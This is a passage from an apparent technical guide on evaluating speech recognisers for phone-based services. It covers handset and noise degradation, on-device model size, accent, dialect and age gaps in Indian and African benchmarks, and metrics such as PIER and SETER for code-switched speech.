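Ewert, Putze and colleagues used the impulse responses of the same 20 phones to test software that detects voice disorders (*Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection*, 2026). Accuracy, averaged over healthy and disordered voices, was 84.0% on the original recordings. It fell by an average of 2.7 points on the simulated phones, but by 12.5 points on the worst one, the Moto G9. About 10% of the software's verdicts changed, so it was less stable than the average loss suggests.

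The result for the Moto G9 needs checking on a real phone. Ewert and colleagues attribute it to a weak response between 0.5 and 2 kHz, but Salvi and colleagues describe the phone's response as almost flat. The phone also mutes sounds it doesn't classify as speech, so it may have suppressed part of the sweeping tone. The simulation would then wrongly remove the same frequencies from a voice.

### Echo, clipping and invented words

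*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied simulated damage to real human speech in four languages. Its benchmark, WildASR, includes echo lasting 0.4 to 1.6 seconds, distances of 4 to 16 metres, and clipping that flattens the top 40% of the waveform's values. The error rates are averages for seven recognisers on conversations, measured as word error rate (WER) for English and character error rate for the other languages.

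| Damage | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 14.6% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| Echo | 31.9% | 25.7% | 45.3% | 46.6% |
| Distance | 26.0% | 23.1% | 33.7% | 40.1% |
| Clipping | 30.6% | 37.3% | 52.0% | 46.6% |
| Landline codec (G.711) | 20.5% | 16.9% | 29.1% | 24.8% |
| Older mobile codec (GSM) | 22.9% | 25.0% | 33.8% | 47.6% |

Echo added 12 points in English and 27 in Korean, so a test in English is a poor guide to how well a service will work in another language. None of the four languages is short of training data, and the effect could be even larger in languages that have little.

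One weak recogniser can distort these averages. In read English, distance raised the average WER from 4.1% to 15.8%, largely because Nova 2 reached 71.0%. The other six recognisers had WERs between 5.1% and 8.9% at a distance, and their average rose by less than three points. Individual results are therefore a better guide than the average for a team choosing a recogniser.

Averages also hide the worst recordings. When Tay and colleagues increased the echo in steps, the overall WER of the model Qwen2-Audio rose gradually, but its 90th percentile, the error rate that the worst tenth of recordings exceed, rose faster. They suggest setting the limit for acceptable audio at the point where the 90th percentile starts to rise sharply.

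Damaged audio can also make a recogniser produce words that nobody said. In one example, the clipped words "ah yeah" became "I'm with breast". In another, a long sentence sent through a phone codec came out mostly as repeated "[sigh]" labels. Bursts of noise inserted between phrases raised the average error rate to 138.7% in Japanese conversations and 140.5% in Korean ones, which is possible only if recognisers add a lot of text. People who listened to samples from the benchmark had an error rate of 4.7%, so most of the speech was still intelligible.

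Tay and colleagues measured how often difficult speech leads to invented content, including in English recordings cut off partway, where the rate was 6–12%, and very short English utterances, where it was 21–39%. They didn't measure the rate for clipping or echo. The high rate for short utterances matters for any service that asks "how many millilitres?" and expects a single number back. A tester can apply clipping to recordings of such answers and count how often the service saves a number the caller never said.

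### Running the recogniser on the phone

A recogniser that runs on the phone works without a connection, but it is limited by the phone's memory and processor. *NPUsper* (2026) reports that Whisper's large version ran out of memory even on a Galaxy S25, a high-end phone.

*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) compared three sizes of the Omnilingual recogniser on unscripted speech in 14 African languages. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

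| Parameters | Average WER | Kinyarwanda | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32.2% | 10.4% | 50.2% |
| 1 billion | 33.9% | 13.8% | 36.6% |
| 300 million | 39.2% | 21.5% | 40.1% |

The smallest version is on average seven points less accurate than the largest. Its error rate is twice as high in Kinyarwanda but lower in Hausa. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether even the smallest version would be fast enough on a cheap phone.

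A more accurate model can be too slow to use. In *Offline AI Modules* (2026), a 94-million-parameter recogniser for Ethiopian languages took about 3 seconds per utterance on weak hardware, with a WER of 29% in Amharic. A 600-million-parameter version lowered the WER to 25% but took 15 seconds, which is too slow for conversation. In Oromo, both had error rates above 70% even on fast hardware, so the service needs more Oromo recordings more urgently than better phones.

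Developers also shrink models by storing each parameter with fewer bits. In *TARQ* (2026), this reduced Whisper large's memory use from 3.9 to 1.8 gigabytes. Compression increases errors mainly on difficult audio. In *Quantizing Whisper-small* (2025), compressing Whisper base to 4 bits raised WER from 5.1% to 6.1% on clear English but from 12.9% to 18.1% on a harder set. Small models can also have weaknesses that don't appear in quiet tests. With background speech at 10 dB, *Earlybird* (2026), a recogniser with 29 million parameters, had a WER of 32.0%, compared with 8.9% for Whisper base. A team should therefore test the exact compressed model it plans to install, with noise and other voices in the background.

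Training a small model for one language can make up for its size. The single-language models in *Flavors of Moonshine* (2025) outperformed a Whisper model nine times their size, and FarmerChat's on-device recogniser beat three cloud systems on raw audio.

### Choosing the phones and reporting the worst

The test should use the phone models that callers own. An app can log the model with each recording, but an ordinary call usually doesn't reveal it, so the team has to ask a sample of callers or have field staff check. The test should include the most common models and the oldest phones still in regular use. Borrowed or bought used handsets are better than new ones, and testing two handsets of the most common model will show whether one is faulty.

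Suppose a voice service gets the dose right in 90 of 100 calls on each of four phones, but in only 50 of 100 on a fifth. The mean is 82%. If half the callers own the fifth phone, the service gets only 70% of doses right overall, and only 50% for those callers. The report should therefore give the mean, the mean weighted by ownership and the score of the worst phone. With few recordings per phone, one of them may come last by chance, so the team should retest it on new recordings before concluding that the handset is at fault.

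There is little evidence on cheap handsets. Of these studies, only AISHELL-1 compares transcription errors by type of phone, and its phones are about a decade old. None reports results for feature phones, which many people in Sub-Saharan Africa still use to go online. In *Voice of India* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's WER rose from 13.4% on the best-sounding quarter of the Indian recordings to 23.4% on the worst-sounding quarter, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of handset, noise and distance. A team serving feature-phone users will have to make its own recordings on those phones to find out how much accuracy it will lose.

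## Accents, dialects, age and other differences between speakers

Two farmers using the same phone in the same quiet room can get very different results because they differ in accent, dialect, age or speaking rate. A tester can't add these differences to a recording the way she can add pump noise, since she can't record the same farmer with and without her accent. She has to compare groups of people instead, so the result depends on who takes part and how she combines their scores.

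### What an average hides

Suppose nine in ten users of a service have a WER of 12.2% and the remaining tenth have a WER of 40%. If everyone says about the same number of words, the overall WER is:

0.9 × 12.2% + 0.1 × 40% = 15%

A service with a WER of 15% for every user would get the same score. Three other figures tell the two services apart:

- **Group gap:** the difference in error rate between two groups, here 27.8 points.
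- **Worst-group error rate:** the error rate of the group that fares worst, here 40%.
- **Spread across speakers:** how much WER varies from person to person. The tester calculates it for each speaker, then reports the median and the 90th percentile.

The gap in WER between two groups of speakers can shrink without the service improving for anyone. If an update raises the majority's WER from 12.2% to 20% and leaves the minority's at 40%, the gap falls from 27.8 points to 20. A team should therefore report the worst group's error rate as well as the gap.

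A group average can also hide speakers whom the system recognises poorly. If 20 older callers have an average WER of 20%, all of them could be close to 20%, or 16 could be at 10% and four at 60%. Those four may share something the tester didn't record, such as missing teeth or a village dialect. Checking each caller's score can reveal such a group.

The size of the gap also depends on how the tester groups accents. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) groups English accents in three ways: native, second-language and foreign; native and non-native; and standard American and everything else. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 5% for Americans, 7% for Britons, 20% for Nigerians and 30% for Vietnamese speakers, with equal amounts of speech from each. Comparing Americans with everyone else gives a gap of 14 points. Comparing native with non-native speakers gives 19, and comparing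 native with foreign speakers gives 24 if the Nigerians count as second-language speakers. The transcripts are the same in all three cases, so a team should choose its groups before it sees any results.

### Finding the speakers

The groups of speakers tested should reflect the people the service is for. For a farmers' phone line, the tester would normally recruit speakers by region, dialect, age, sex and schooling, and include people with speech impairments.

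For the same budget, many speakers with a few clips each are more informative than a few speakers with many clips, because a second hour of one person's speech mostly repeats the first hour's information about their voice. *Voice of India* is a benchmark of unscripted phone-style conversations in 15 languages, with 306,230 utterances from 36,691 people. It has about 53 seconds of audio per person overall, but 24 seconds in Telugu, which has 7,833 speakers, and nearly five minutes in Kannada, which has 320. Each speaker therefore has much more influence on the Kannada score than on the Telugu score.

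*The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, describes two test sets, one in Hindi and one in Indian English, that were also designed to include many speakers. They contain speech from 4,888 people, with labels for region, age, education, occupation and handset. On the Indian English set, models with nearly identical overall scores differed substantially in their scores for individual regions.

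*Voice of India* grouped districts into 139 clusters with similar dialects and sampled each in proportion to its population in the 2011 census. Proportional sampling suits an overall error rate but leaves few people in small groups. If 2% of users speak a dialect, a proportional sample of 500 people includes only ten of them. To compare groups, a team could recruit 50 speakers of each dialect, then weight each group by its share of users to calculate the overall error rate.

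How a team recruits speakers can exclude some of them. *Voice of India* recruited through Josh Talks, an online platform with millions of users. Many contributors had cheap smartphones and unstable connections, but they all had to be able to use the platform. A team working on a service for people who can't read should also recruit through clinics, farmers' groups and disability organisations, and play the prompts aloud.

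Quality checks can then remove speakers the test needs. The same team discarded recordings with low sound-quality scores and used software to filter out speech in the wrong language. Such software might also reject a strong dialect. A tester should count how many clips each group loses at each check, and ask someone who knows the dialect to listen to a sample of the rejected clips.

The contributors to *Voice of India* gave informed consent and were paid, and an ethics committee approved the procedure. When participants have little schooling, someone should explain aloud, in their own language, who will hear the recordings and how to withdraw them. It's fairer to pay for time than for accepted clips, because the people software understands worst may also have the most clips rejected. Awobade and colleagues paid transcribers $10–50 an hour, but these transcribers were college-educated and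 aged 18–35, and such people may not know an older farmer's dialect words.

For speakers with speech impairments, individual scores are more useful than a group average because stammering and slurred speech can cause quite different errors. A long block in the middle of a word could make voice activity detection end the turn too soon, so this test should also use the live service's turn detection rather than hand-cut clips.

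### Region and dialect in India

*Voice of India* scored 14 recognisers with orthographically informed WER, which accepts variant spellings. These are the results for three of the stronger systems in six languages.

| Language | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | IndicConformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| Urdu | 7.0% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| Malayalam | 18.9% | 21.7% | 26.0% |
| Chhattisgarhi | 17.6% | 17.2% | 31.6% |
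| Bhojpuri | 20.9% | 18.4% | 35.4% |
| Maithili | 24.8% | 25.6% | 24.7% |

The team treats a word error rate (WER) of 20% as the limit of practical usability. Sarvam Audio, the best system overall, exceeds that limit on Bhojpuri and Maithili. Gemini stays within it on Bhojpuri, but no system does on Maithili. The limit is only a rule of thumb, and a service with a WER of 18% could still get many doses wrong.

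The 2011 census classifies Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi under Hindi, so a service advertised as supporting Hindi may well receive calls in both. IndicConformer makes about four times as many errors in them as in Hindi, which a team that tested only standard Hindi would not discover.

The transcription method may favour IndicConformer. Human transcribers started from machine-made drafts, and IndicConformer produced the drafts in Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. It ranks first or second in those four languages and no higher than fourth in the others. The model may simply be good at them, and annotators checked each transcript repeatedly. But corrected drafts tend to keep some of the recogniser's wording, so a team shouldn't produce its drafts with a recogniser it also plans to test.

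Average WER across four models ranges by district from about 4% in Nainital to 44% in Mannarakkat. Much of this difference comes from language, since most people in Nainital speak Hindi and most in Mannarakkat speak Malayalam. To find out whether a region's accent causes errors, testers have to compare speakers of the same language.

The most extreme result is for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, far from where the language is usually spoken. Their WERs were 55–65%, several times the best systems' rates for the language. The benchmark has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers across 67 districts, so this result may rest on a handful of people. It's a good reason to recruit more migrants, but too little evidence to estimate how badly the service fails them.

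Differences by sex, age and income were smaller, and some may be unexpected. Recognisers did better on women's speech by 3.1 to 4.3 points, and worse on speakers aged 18 to 22 than on those over 45. People with higher incomes had slightly higher error rates, possibly because they mix in more English. The team calls these differences small, but a gap of three or four points would be sizeable compared with Sarvam Audio's average WER of about 14% across the 15 languages.

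### African languages with the same average

AfriVox-v2, a benchmark that Awobade and colleagues built from unscripted speech in 20 African languages, shows that average results across languages are a poor predictor of results in any one language. Its main comparison covers 14 of the 20.

| Language | Sahara-v2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Omnilingual, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 | 23.8% | 32.1% | 32.2% |
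| Swahili | 7.1% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Kinyarwanda | 6.6% | 16.5% | 10.4% |
| Hausa | 28.5% | 26.9% | 50.2% |
| Luganda | 39.3% | 31.5% | 42.2% |
| Fulani | 35.2% | 72.9% | 55.7% |

Gemini and Omnilingual have nearly the same average, but Gemini makes about half as many errors in Hausa and far more in Fulani. Sahara-v2 has the best average but does worse than Gemini in Hausa and Luganda.

Awobade and colleagues work at Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2. They ran every model under the same conditions, but their data cleaning may have helped their own model. To find bad recordings, they listened to clips on which their best-performing model had an unusually high WER and removed the faulty ones. A faulty clip that only a rival model transcribed badly would have stayed in. It would be fairer to check clips that any of the models got badly wrong.

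Some of the language scores are also less reliable than they look. The benchmark has only 46 sentences in Fulani, compared with over 2,000 in Hausa. Sahara-v2's overall WER in Hausa is 28.5%, but its WER is lower on every one of the ten topics the researchers sorted the speech into, ranging from 13.9% for agriculture to 18.9% for telecoms. An average can't be higher than all its parts, so the two sets of figures must come from different mixes of recordings. A team that saw only the agriculture figure would expect about half as many errors as the overall figure indicates.

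Microsoft Research's *Paza* project runs a public leaderboard, PazaBench, with 39 African languages and 52 models. It reports character error rate, WER and transcription speed for each language, and combines read, conversational and broadcast speech from public and community collections. A team can use it to quickly shortlist recognisers for a language, but none of the three measures shows how results differ between speakers, so the team still has to test its shortlist on its own callers.

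In the project's field tests, farmers in Kenya tried early Kikuyu and Swahili models on phones and told the researchers which errors disrupted them most. A leaderboard can't provide this information, and Microsoft Research used it in later training.

### Separating accent from everything else

Accents also cause recognition errors within a single language. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found that commercial recognisers made about twice as many errors on African American English as on standard American English. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 systems on 79 hours of African-accented English from 11 countries, covering 108 accents. It used LibriSpeech, the standard test of English read aloud, for comparison.

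| Recogniser | LibriSpeech | African English, read aloud | African English, conversation | African names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet 0.6B | 1.7% | 30.2% | 11.2% | 41.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.0% | 26.5% | 13.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not tested | 26.5% | 12.5% | 37.8% |
| Sahara V2 | not tested | 11.8% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

Much of the jump from 2% to over 25% probably comes from the words rather than the accent. The African sentences read aloud include clinical text, which is full of terms that recognisers rarely encounter. In conversation, Parakeet's error rate was 11.2%, the same as on a standard set of recorded meetings. The results in the names column, which also covers numbers and spoken commands, support this explanation. For a service that takes down names or account numbers, that column matters more than the one for conversation.

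Sahara V2, another Intron Health model, leads by a wide margin on names and sentences read aloud, but Parakeet narrowly beats it on conversation. The benchmark lists 859 speakers for its 108 accents, or about eight per accent. That is enough speakers to show a broad problem with African English, but too few per accent to tell which accent is recognized least accurately.

Accent matters a great deal even when speakers read the same text, which removes differences in vocabulary. *Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight English speech datasets, most of them recordings of people with different accents reading set texts. For each dataset, it measured the gap in WER between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average WER. Averaged over the 16 systems, this gap ranged from 9 points, between standard southern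 British and Irish speakers, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

The gap narrowed significantly over the four years in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the newest system, Omnilingual, had a gap back at the average for the whole period. The lack of progress partly reflects the choice of systems, since some developers were trying to support more languages or reproduce Whisper with open data rather than get the best possible English. But in the other set that improved, even the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points.

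Metzger and colleagues also found that the error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose by up to 65 points from one generation of systems to the next. A team should therefore rerun its group tests whenever it changes or updates the recogniser, even if the new version is better on average.

### Leaderboards and the missing accent scores

Developers have had little reason to look for such setbacks. Only 12 of the 61 English evaluations in the technical reports that Metzger and colleagues examined considered different accents.

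The Open ASR Leaderboard, a widely used ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has begun to test models on different accents. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) introduced about 30 hours of recordings with American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents. The recordings are private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to them. To discourage tuning further, the leaderboard publishes one average for the American sets and another for all the others, but no score for any single accent.

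This protects the ranking but hides the error rate for the worst group. The non-American average counts each of its six sets equally, and only two of them are Indian English. If a model had a WER of 6% on the other four and 20% on the two Indian ones, its average would be 10.7%. A team in Delhi couldn't tell that model from one that scored 10.7% on every set. The main ranking also excludes the private sets unless the user switches them on.

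None of those five accents is African. In November 2026 the leaderboard added two that are, as Bezzam (2026) announced in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*. For a service in Lagos, a Nigerian English score is a much better guide than a non-American average. It still doesn't cover callers who speak Hausa or Yoruba, and the team would need its own recordings to find out how well the recogniser works for older callers or those with little schooling.

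### Children's voices

Age can cause larger gaps than accent. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* reports that leading recognisers, as of June 2025, had a WER of 6–7% on adult English and 40–76% on children under six. Young children have different voices from adults, and they drop or swap sounds, so they may say "nana" for "banana".

DrivenData then released a model trained on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children. It makes roughly half as many errors as the leading open alternatives, but it is still much less accurate for the youngest children than for the rest.

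| Age | WER |
|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31% |
| 5–7 | 11% |
| 8–11 | 10% |
| 12 and over | 5% |

The oldest group was recorded making individual speech sounds rather than talking normally, so the last drop may not be due to age. All the speech is in English, and few languages have close to 372 hours of recordings from children. Results are likely to be worse for a reading service for young children in Odia, or for a health line that children often call on behalf of a grandparent.

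### Synthetic accents

Recruiting hundreds of people is slow, but a speech synthesiser can produce the same sentence in a dozen accents within minutes. τ-Voice, for example, gives its simulated callers different accents. Synthesis also gives the tester more control than human speakers would, because every voice says the same words at the same speed with no background noise. The tester can generate the recordings again whenever the service adds a question.

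A synthetic accent only approximates how a group speaks, and it may exaggerate a few well-known sounds or smooth them away. A single synthetic voice also can't show the variation across speakers, which is often what a team most needs to know. The text usually stays in the standard language, while a dialect speaker would use different words and grammar, hesitate, and start again. The languages that most need testing are the least likely to have a convincing synthetic voice, because building one also takes recordings.

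A small check can show how far to trust a synthetic dialect voice. The tester asks 20 or 30 speakers of the dialect to read the same sentences as the synthetic voice, then runs both sets of recordings through several recognisers. If the recognisers rank in the same order on both sets, with a similar gap, the synthetic voice can be used for routine checks after each update. If not, a good score on synthetic speech doesn't show that a recogniser will work for real callers. Even when the two sets agree, the results cover only speech read aloud, so testing for spontaneous calls still requires recordings of real speakers.

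### What callers do to be understood

In *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition*, Liang (2026) surveyed speakers from four dialect communities in the United States about being misunderstood by speech recognisers. They described pronouncing words with exaggerated care, switching to another way of speaking and managing their frustration. Many blamed themselves even though they knew that developers had neglected their dialect, and some gave up on the technology.

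An error rate doesn't measure this effort. If a farmer drops her dialect and gets through on the third attempt, the recogniser may have a 0% error rate on that last recording. Liang's participants were Americans, and callers to a farm line may react differently. Testers can find out by saving first attempts separately and asking people afterwards whether they spoke as they would to a neighbour.

Speaking slowly may not improve recognition. In *Voice of India*, IndicConformer had a WER of 27.6% on the slowest speech and 24.8% on speech at a moderate pace. Very short answers are also harder to recognise. Amazon's recogniser had a WER of 18.7% on utterances under two seconds and 10.5% on those longer than five. These comparisons involve different people and sentences, so they don't prove that slowing down makes recognition worse for a given caller. Still, a prompt that tells callers to "speak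 slowly and use one word" is worth testing before it goes live.

When users give up, the service can appear to improve even though the recogniser hasn't changed. In the example with an overall WER of 15%, suppose that half of the users with a 40% error rate stop calling. The other half now make up about 5% of the remaining users, and the overall WER falls to 13.7%. A team that tracks only live calls would record this as progress. To catch it, the team needs to know which groups have stopped calling, and to phone some of those people and ask why.

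## Speakers who switch languages mid-sentence

A farmer in Kenya might give an instruction in Swahili but say the dose, "fifteen millilitres", in English. Moving between languages within a conversation or a sentence is called code-switching. Swahili is the matrix language here because it supplies the grammar, and English is the embedded language. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Agro, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes switches within a sentence as the hardest kind for speech systems. Of the 127 papers it reviews, about 76% deal with Mandarin, Hindi or Arabic mixed with English. A team whose callers mix Swahili or Yoruba with English has much less research to draw on.

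### Where recognition breaks

Some recognisers identify the language being spoken and then transcribe everything in that language. In *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure, which identifies the language once per segment of audio. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure can't change languages within a sentence, so it treats an English word in an Arabic sentence as Arabic. Checking the language at every segment, instead of only at the start of the session, lowered Azure's average word error rate (WER) by 2 points, but it doesn't help when a speaker switches languages within a segment.

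A single switched word also gives a language detector very little audio. *Phrase-Localized Language-Contrastive Guidance* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, found language identification unreliable for single English words in Korean sentences because each word lasts less than a second. One-word switches are the most common kind in natural conversation.

A developer can often skip detection by telling the recogniser which language to expect. A Swahili setting may help with most of the farmer's sentence, but it can also make the recogniser write "fifteen" as a similar-sounding Swahili word or leave it out. Ashungafac and colleagues give an example of such an omission, in which a Swahili speaker describing some building work keeps using the English phrase "plaster work". Omnilingual, which had been told to expect Swahili, left out the phrase every time. In a cascade, the language model would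 receive a sentence about unspecified work.

Other models translate when they should transcribe. Gupta and colleagues ran Whisper on mixed speech without a language setting, and it picked one language and translated the rest into English. Its WER was 16.1% on Spanish–English and 149.4% on Mandarin–English. A translation can still be useful. On Spanish–English, only 7.3% of the answers based on Whisper's transcripts were wrong (the answer error rate). Deepgram's Nova-3 had a much lower WER, 4.2%, but a higher answer error rate, 8.8%. On Mandarin–English, about half of the answers based on Whisper's transcripts were wrong.

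Models that take written instructions can copy those instructions into the transcript. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026), a study of English–Yoruba speech, Qwen2-Audio did this in about a third of its transcripts. A more direct instruction reduced the share to 0.2%. A team should therefore test the exact prompt its service will use.

### Borrowed words and the choice of script

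Some apparent errors on mixed speech are only differences in spelling. In an Amharic recording from Ashungafac and colleagues, the human transcriber wrote "professor", "America", "Williams College" and "Yale University" in Latin letters. Gemini and Omnilingual wrote them all in Ethiopic script, and each one counted as an error in the WER. "Professor" is arguably now an Amharic word with its own conventional spelling, unlike "Williams College". Some of Gemini's 20-point deficit to the best system on Amharic may therefore come from writing such words in Ethiopic script.

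The same problem affects Arabic and Persian. Abdoli and colleagues describe a Persian transcript with a WER of 30.8% whose only "errors" were English words written in Persian letters. On Egyptian Arabic–English, ElevenLabs had a WER of 13.1% and Google 59.7%, but on BERTScore, which compares meaning, they scored 0.939 and 0.804. Abdoli and colleagues conclude that WER exaggerates the gap about threefold. That figure is doubtful because a given difference in BERTScore has no fixed equivalent in WER.

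A better check is to convert both texts to one script and recalculate WER. Agro and colleagues describe several such measures. One transliterates both texts, another compares their pronunciations, and a third, PolyWER, accepts either a transliteration or a translation. A script mismatch can inflate WER even within Chinese. Gemini wrote traditional characters where Gupta and colleagues' reference used simplified ones, and converting them cut its WER from 16.7% to 9.0% without changing its answer error rate.

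### Counting words and counting switches

A tester also needs to know how much mixing a recording contains. The usual measure is the code-mixing index:

code-mixing index = 100 × (1 − words in the most common language / words that belong to a language)

The second count leaves out names, abbreviations and anything else that belongs to neither language. An index of 0 means the sentence is all in one language, and with two languages the maximum is 50. A sentence with seven Swahili words and three English ones has an index of 100 × (1 − 7/10), or 30.

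The index does not depend on where the English words fall in a sentence. Counting switch points can distinguish two sentences that have the same index. A switch point is a word in a different language from the word before it. Here S stands for a Swahili word and E for an English one.

| | English in one final block | English scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | S S S S S S S E E E | S E S E S E S S S S |
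| Code-mixing index | 30 | 30 |
| Switch points | 1 | 6 |

Three English words in a Swahili sentence can produce at most six switches, since each can cause one switch into English and another back to Swahili. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (Srivastava and Singh, 2021) describes the I-index, which divides the number of switches by the number of neighbouring word pairs. The I-index is 1/9, or 0.11, for the first sentence and 6/9, or 0.67, for the second. A later version of the code-mixing index also includes switches, with weights that the researcher chooses, so researchers should report which version they use.

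None of these measures reflects whether a sentence makes sense. When Srivastava and Singh swapped "father" and "hospital" in a Hindi–English sentence about a father staying in hospital, every score stayed the same. Bilingual raters can also disagree about how mixed a sentence is. Three of them rated one sentence, which had an index of 0, at 0, 1 and 9 out of 10.

The index is also a poor guide to difficulty. After allowing for sentence length and the number of switches, Gupta and colleagues found that it predicted transcript errors in only 2 of 32 combinations of recogniser and language pair. More switches raised the odds of an error for six of seven recognisers on French–English, but rarely on the other pairs.

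Abdoli and colleagues found an apparently much stronger effect, but part of it probably reflects which languages were mixed. They scored each sentence for difficulty, largely by how often it alternates between scripts, and Google's WER rose from 4.4% on the easiest quarter to 61.5% on the hardest. German–English sentences can score at most 4 out of 10 because the two languages share a script. They also make up exactly a quarter of the recordings, so the easiest quarter probably consists almost entirely of them. Across the other three quarters, Google's WER still doubled, from 30.8% to 61.5%, but OpenAI's barely changed, from 46.2% to 45.2%.

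### Scoring the words that matter

Most words in a mixed sentence usually belong to the matrix language, so they dominate WER. Ugan, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *PIER*, proposed the point-of-interest error rate, or PIER, which counts errors only on words that the tester has marked:

PIER = errors on marked words / number of marked words

For code-switching, the marked words are the embedded ones, such as the English words in the Swahili sentence.

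Okocha and Grant measure errors at and around the points where speakers switch languages. Their switch-entry token error rate (SETER) is the share of switch points that the recogniser gets wrong or leaves out. Their switch-point error rate (SPER) also includes nearby words. SPER@1 covers each switch point and the words immediately before and after it, and SPER@3 extends this to three words on either side.

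Suppose a recogniser transcribes the Swahili perfectly but drops all three English words.

| Measure | English in one final block | English scattered |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 30% | 30% |
| PIER | 100% | 100% |
| SETER | 100% (1 of 1) | 50% (3 of 6) |
| SPER@1 | 67% (2 of 3) | 38% (3 of 8) |

PIER shows most clearly that the English words are missing from the transcript. SETER falls to 50% in the scattered sentence because half of the sentence's switch points are Swahili words, which the recogniser got right. Testers who use SETER should therefore report switches into each language separately.

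These measures matter most when improving a recogniser, because total WER can fall while errors on switched words rise. Suppose a test has 900 Spanish words and 100 English ones, and the recogniser gets 270 of the Spanish words and 40 of the English ones wrong, for a WER of 31%. If more training reduces the Spanish errors to 220 but raises the English ones to 60, WER improves to 28% while PIER worsens from 40% to 60%.

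Ugan and colleagues showed this with real recordings. They trained Whisper's large version further on Spanish and English recordings, none of which mixed the two languages. On Spanish–English conversations, its WER fell from 29.4% to 27.9%, but its PIER rose from 36.4% to 50.8%. But the same kind of training on Arabic and English lowered both error rates, WER from 52.8% to 39.7% and PIER slightly, from 59.0% to 57.2%.

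### Choosing a language setting

PIER also shows a problem with language settings. These results are for the original Whisper model, with PIER calculated only on the utterances that mix languages and WER on the whole test set.

| Language setting | Spanish–English WER | Spanish–English PIER | Arabic–English WER | Arabic–English PIER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 29.4% | 36.4% | 52.8% | 59.0% |
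| Spanish or Arabic | 30.6% | 59.9% | 53.9% | 70.8% |
| English | 42.6% | 33.3% | 103.8% | 38.8% |

Whisper's WER is almost the same whether it detects the language automatically or is set to the matrix language. But setting it to Spanish raises the error rate on English words from 36% to 60%. If callers say doses or product names in English, this setting could make the service fail much more often with little change in WER. Setting Whisper to English has the opposite effect, and on Arabic it makes most of the transcript useless.

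A third option is to specify both languages in the recogniser's settings. Agro and colleagues cite an experiment in which this improved Whisper's transcripts of mixed speech, even though its developers hadn't trained it to accept two languages at once. A team should try every language setting its recogniser offers and compare errors on the switched words as well as total WER.

Some speakers switch languages within a word, as in the German "gedownloadet" (downloaded). In German speech, Whisper's large version got 30% of separate English words wrong, but 45% of these mixed words. If callers use mixed words, a test should include them.

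### English and Yoruba

Okocha and Grant tested 11 systems on 2,000 short English–Yoruba utterances, which averaged 2.6 language switches each. The Parakeet recogniser and the audio model Kimi-Audio had nearly the same word error rate (WER), 66.1% and 66.2%. Kimi-Audio had a lower error rate at switches (SETER), 66.8% against Parakeet's 68.9%. This difference is statistically reliable but small, and neither system would be usable.

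When each language was scored separately, the eight systems that produced reasonable transcripts got 33–46% of English words wrong and at least 96.6% of Yoruba words wrong. Total WER did not show which systems were better at Yoruba. Ignoring Yoruba's tone marks barely changed the scores, because most of the words were wrong even with the marks removed.

Okocha and Grant also report that systems got 95–100% of words wrong at switches into Yoruba, compared with 40–53% at switches into English. They suggest that the models are biased against switching into Yoruba, but the error rate at those switches is about the same as for Yoruba words in general, so the models may simply be bad at recognizing Yoruba. There is more evidence that switching itself causes errors in English, where errors were somewhat more frequent right after a switch than on English words overall.

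None of the 11 systems was built specifically for African languages. AfriSwitch, the benchmark by Ashungafac and colleagues, shows that a system built for these languages can recognise much more Yoruba.

### AfriSwitch

AfriSwitch contains 61.36 hours of podcasts and online videos in 16 African languages and language varieties. Bilingual transcribers produced the text. Software then marked the English words, and people checked a sample. The 18,861 utterances contain 78,333 switches.

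Ashungafac and colleagues report that Swahili has by far the most switches per utterance, but its clips are unusually long, averaging about 21 seconds compared with 8 for Wolof. Ranking the languages by switches per minute of recording gives a different order.

| Language | Code-mixing index | Switches per utterance | Switches per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof | 17.5 | 5.0 | 39 |
| Yoruba | 22.9 | 5.3 | 33 |
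| Swahili | 25.7 | 10.3 | 29 |
| Luganda | 25.6 | 4.0 | 20 |
| Akan | 28.2 | 2.9 | 13 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 4.2 | 1.5 | 10 |

Akan has the highest index but few switches, so its speakers tend to stay in each language for longer. Nigerian Pidgin scores low on both measures, but most of its vocabulary comes from English, so it is hard to tell which words are switches.

Ashungafac and colleagues have so far tested five systems on 12 of the 16 varieties. The table gives WER for four of them.

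| Language | Sahara V2.5 | Omnilingual | Gemini 3.6 | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 24.6% | 52.0% | 45.1% | 51.8% |
| Afrikaans | 26.5% | 30.4% | 36.9% | 26.0% |
| Wolof | 28.3% | 36.8% | 64.4% | 66.4% |
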